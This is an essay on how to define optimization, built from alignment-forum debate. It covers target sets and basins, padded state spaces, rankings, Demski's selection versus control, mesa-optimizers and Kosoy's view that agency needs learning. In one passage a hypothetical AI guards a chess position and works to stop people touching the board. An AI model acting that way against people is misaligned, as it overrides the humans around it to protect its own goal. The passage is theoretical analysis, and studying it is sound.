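*Defining optimization* describes a more extreme version of the problem, in which one declares whatever a system did to be its objective. Even a rock would then be optimizing for staying where it is. The wiki doesn't consider this a serious threat to a definition, but it says a good definition should clear it up. The number of steps remaining is a less arbitrary objective because it is defined only if the system converges. That requirement excludes the rock, which doesn't go back when someone moves it, but not the program that sets a variable to 0.

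### Must the objective be simple?

A natural reply is that only some objectives should count. A comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* suggests that any goal attributed to a system should be simple in some background language. This counts against an objective that is just an exact record of everything the system did, because that record would take a long time to write out.

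Requiring an objective to have a short description does not rule out the number of steps remaining as an objective. The procedure for computing it, "Run the rule until the state is in the target set, and count the steps," is only slightly longer than a description of the rule and the target set. Any system with a short description therefore has an objective with a short description.

One could instead require that the objective be computable without running the system. Some systems would fail this test, such as a program that halves even numbers, replaces an odd number *x* with 3*x* + 1, and stops at 1. It takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27 and 18 from 28, and the obvious way to find these step counts is to run the program.

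But the doubling program passes the test. In binary, its state goes from 0101 to 1010, 0100, 1000 and 0000, gaining a trailing zero at each step, so the number of steps remaining is 4 minus the number of trailing zeros. The program that sets a variable to 0 passes even more easily, because its objective is 0 if the variable is 0 and 1 otherwise. The token ring also passes, because one can compute *V* from a list of the machines' numbers, although no machine in the ring could do so. The test thus excludes some erratic systems but admits a program that only sets a variable to 0. It also needs a limit on memory, because otherwise a table listing *h* for every state would satisfy it.

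The reply is more convincing as an account of what makes an objective useful. We have to know the target set before we can count the steps to it, so we can't use *h* to predict where a system is heading, as we could with a better objective. *Global Convergence of Multiplicative Updates for the Matrix Mechanism* (Rush, 2026) analyzes an update rule for a list of numbers *v* that arises in private machine learning. With Google's Gemini 3, Rush proved that the rule converges to the only global optimum of an explicit function *J*.

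When *v* is a single positive number and *m* is a positive constant, the rule and the function reduce to

*v* ← √(*mv*) and *J*(*v*) = 2√(*mv*) − *v*.

*J* is highest at *v* = *m*. With *m* = 4, a run that starts at *v* = 1 goes to 2, 2.83 and 3.36 and approaches 4, while *J* rises from 3 to 3.66, 3.90 and 3.97 and also approaches 4. Anyone who knows *J* can find the limit by calculus without running the rule. The number of steps remaining would be useless here, because in exact arithmetic the run never reaches its limit.

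### Padding the state space

Flint suggested in the comments measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. If each halving of the number of possible states counts as one bit, a five-machine token ring, which goes from 3,125 states to a cycle of 25, scores about 7 bits. Newton's method for √2 scores about 63, because nearly half of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of the estimate lead to the same number. But a program that just sets a 64-bit variable to 0 scores higher, at 64, and would score 128 if the variable were twice as long.

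A commenter pointed out that one can raise any system's score by adding useless variables that the update rule resets to zero at every step. Ten such bits multiply the ring's basin by 1,024 and add nothing to its target set, so the ratio of basin to target set rises from 125 to 128,000, but the ring passes its token no better than before.

The commenter proposed choosing the simplest state space that describes the system, but doubted that this would settle the matter because people with different background languages may disagree about what is simplest. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, also depends on the choice of programming language, but changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount. The commenter hoped for a similar bound for state spaces but thought there might not be one.

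A second proposal was to consider how many other optimizing systems have the same target set, and to rate a system lower if its target is easy to reach. This doesn't separate Newton's method from the dull cases, because a program that repeatedly sets its variable to 1.41421356237309492 has the same target and a larger basin. Newton's method is impressive because nobody had to put the answer into the program, and the sizes of the target set and the basin don't reflect that.

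One could also remove any variable that has no effect on the others. That would exclude the ten extra bits, but not a program whose only variable is the one it sets to zero. Someone trying to inflate a score could also get around this rule by letting the extra variables slightly affect the rest of the system.

Under reversible physical laws, two different states of a closed system never lead to the same later state, so the set of possible states can't shrink. As *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) explains, an agent can reduce the entropy of one part of the world only if the entropy of the whole does not fall, for example by releasing waste heat into the surroundings. Resetting a variable to zero therefore requires raising entropy elsewhere. The required increase is the same whether or not anyone needs the variable, so a measure based on heat would count the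 useless bits as much as the useful ones.

Another example in the comments is a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so all the water eventually ends up in the bottle. If the basin contains only states in which the water is already inside, it equals the target set, and this is not an optimizing system. If the basin also includes states in which water is elsewhere in the room, it is one, although the water behaves identically. Requiring the basin to contain *every* state from which the system reaches the target resolves this difficulty, but the dependence on the choice of state space is harder to remove.

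In the same discussion, one reader questioned why the target set should be small, and thought that a system able to get nearly everything into its target ought to count as strong. The essay calls the universe at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all its possible states have close to maximum entropy. A state picked at random would almost certainly be in the target set already, so the universe's tendency to move toward that set makes very little difference.

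A better counterexample to the size requirement is an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position, and which gives up once anything disturbs it. Its basin and target appear identical, as with Flint's bottle cap, yet it might work hard to stop people touching the board. The definition can still count this as optimization if the state includes the whole room and the target excludes states in which someone is reaching for a piece. The AI then moves the room from many states in which the board is under threat to a smaller set in which it is not.

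### Target sets or rankings

Several commenters wanted to replace the target set with a ranking of states or a utility function that scores each state. One argued that moving "toward" a target already requires a way to tell which states are closer, so also dividing states into targets and nontargets adds little. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target state, because going faster is always better. Flint's essay includes the similar case of a person trying to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit. In the review that called the perturbation clause redundant, Kosoy also regarded utility functions as more natural for agents.

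Flint worried that for every system, some ranking would fit. One could require the ranking to have a compact description, but he was uneasy about relying on that, and he wanted the definition to pick out systems that return to their course after a disturbance. The commenter offered a counterexample, a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone takes the rock out, nothing else happens, so only a ranking that treats all states as equal seems to fit. Flint agreed and compared this ranking to a target set that contains every state. In both cases, the degree of optimization should be zero.

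By the end of the exchange, Flint thought that a definition based on rankings was possible but needed a measure of degree. All physical systems tend to climb a ranking by entropy, in which nearly all states rank almost equally, so the measure would have to give that ranking a very low score. It also couldn't depend on the shape of a peak, because the fast traveler's ranking has no peak.

The post *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* points out that using a ranking also requires deciding when to score a run, or how to combine the scores of all its states if it never ends. If lower numbers rank higher and the doubling program starts from 5, its state is worse than the start after one step, better after two, worse after three and best after four. The limit is an obvious state to score when a run converges, but a token ring keeps cycling and has no limit.

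The two approaches may be closer than the exchange suggests. A program that adds 1 to a counter forever has no final target, but from any start it reaches the set of numbers above 1,000, or above any other threshold. If a fault subtracts 100, it reaches each of these sets 100 steps late. Its endless increase can therefore be described as convergence to a sequence of nested target sets, much as Bertsekas used nested boxes for asynchronous iterations. This description keeps Flint's requirement of recovery without needing a final target, though one still has to choose which thresholds matter.

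### Selection and control

The commenter who proposed the rock would have preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning toward a goal, rather than by its outcomes. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that people use "optimization" for two different things and need both.

In selection, a process generates options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one. Trying an option doesn't change the value of the others. At the extreme, evaluating options takes so little effort that the process can check every one and output the best, as exhaustive search does. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile follows only one path, and each action affects which outcomes remain possible. One can measure selection by comparing the output with an option picked at random, but measuring control requires judging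 what would have happened otherwise.

Demski wrote partly in response to a definition of mesa-optimizers, optimizers that arise inside a trained model. That definition requires a system to search internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. It classifies the programs in this section very differently than a test based on recovery from faults does.

| System | Recovers from faults in its working data | Searches with an explicit objective |
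|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, run once | Rarely | Yes |
| Exhaustive search, repaired and repeated | Yes | Yes |
| Newton's method for √2 | Yes, if the estimate stays positive | No |
| Dijkstra's token ring | Yes | No |
| Elimination on linear equations | No | No |

Flint's definition fits control better than selection. A thermostat senses an error and corrects it without comparing options, and Demski thinks a good measure of control would rate thermostats well above bottle caps. A definition limited to internal search would leave out thermostats and plants. It could even leave out a guided missile that steers by formula, although the missile has a goal and a model of its surroundings.

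Many systems combine the two. A chess program searches through many moves, but it can play only one each turn. Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. This can also make a fragile search more robust. If a fault gives one move a falsely high score, the program may play a bad move, but on its next turn it starts a new search from the actual position. Repeating the search lets the program recover from the fault, as endless repetition did for the program that looked for 7.

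Demski considers several ways to make the distinction exact and finds problems with each. The most promising is that only the final output matters in selection, whereas results along the way also matter in control. By this test Newton's method is selection, because a bad estimate in the middle of a run doesn't matter, and the token ring is control, because two machines may print at once until it recovers. But evolution, which Demski regards as selection, looks more like control by the same test. Demski also suggests that the terms may describe two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system, and admits to still being somewhat confused.

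### Kosoy on learning

Kosoy's main criticism of Flint's essay was that its definition omits learning. In Kosoy's view, agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any world in a class toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy argued that if AI risk were simply the risk from optimization, it would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which also push the world toward particular states but need entirely different remedies.

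Flint's essay distinguishes optimizing systems from goal-directed agents, which it treats as a smaller class. Kosoy objected that the essay doesn't explain the difference and that its example of an optimizing system without agency is a tree, not an AI. *Defining optimization* keeps the broad category and leaves the interesting cases to a separate account of agents. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand optimization before agency, but it means the broad definition can't by itself identify the dangerous systems.

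A thermostat shows what learning adds. Suppose it can move a switch up or down, changing the temperature by one degree each time. Moving the switch up warms the room in some houses, but cools it in others where the wiring is reversed. An ordinary thermostat set to 20 degrees moves the switch up whenever the room is too cold, so in a house with reversed wiring it takes the temperature from 17 to 16, 15 and 14, and never recovers.

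A slightly better thermostat stores a guess about the wiring and changes it whenever a move takes the temperature further from 20. If the same house starts at 17 degrees, the temperature falls to 16, the thermostat changes its guess, and the temperature then rises through 17, 18 and 19 to 20. If a fault later corrupts the guess, the thermostat corrects it after the next wrong move.

Flint's definition can represent this difference if the state includes the wiring. The ordinary thermostat's basin then contains only correctly wired houses, except for reversed ones already at exactly 20 degrees, while the better thermostat's basin contains both kinds. But the definition counts both thermostats as optimizing systems, whereas Kosoy's account of agency requires the ability that only the better one has.
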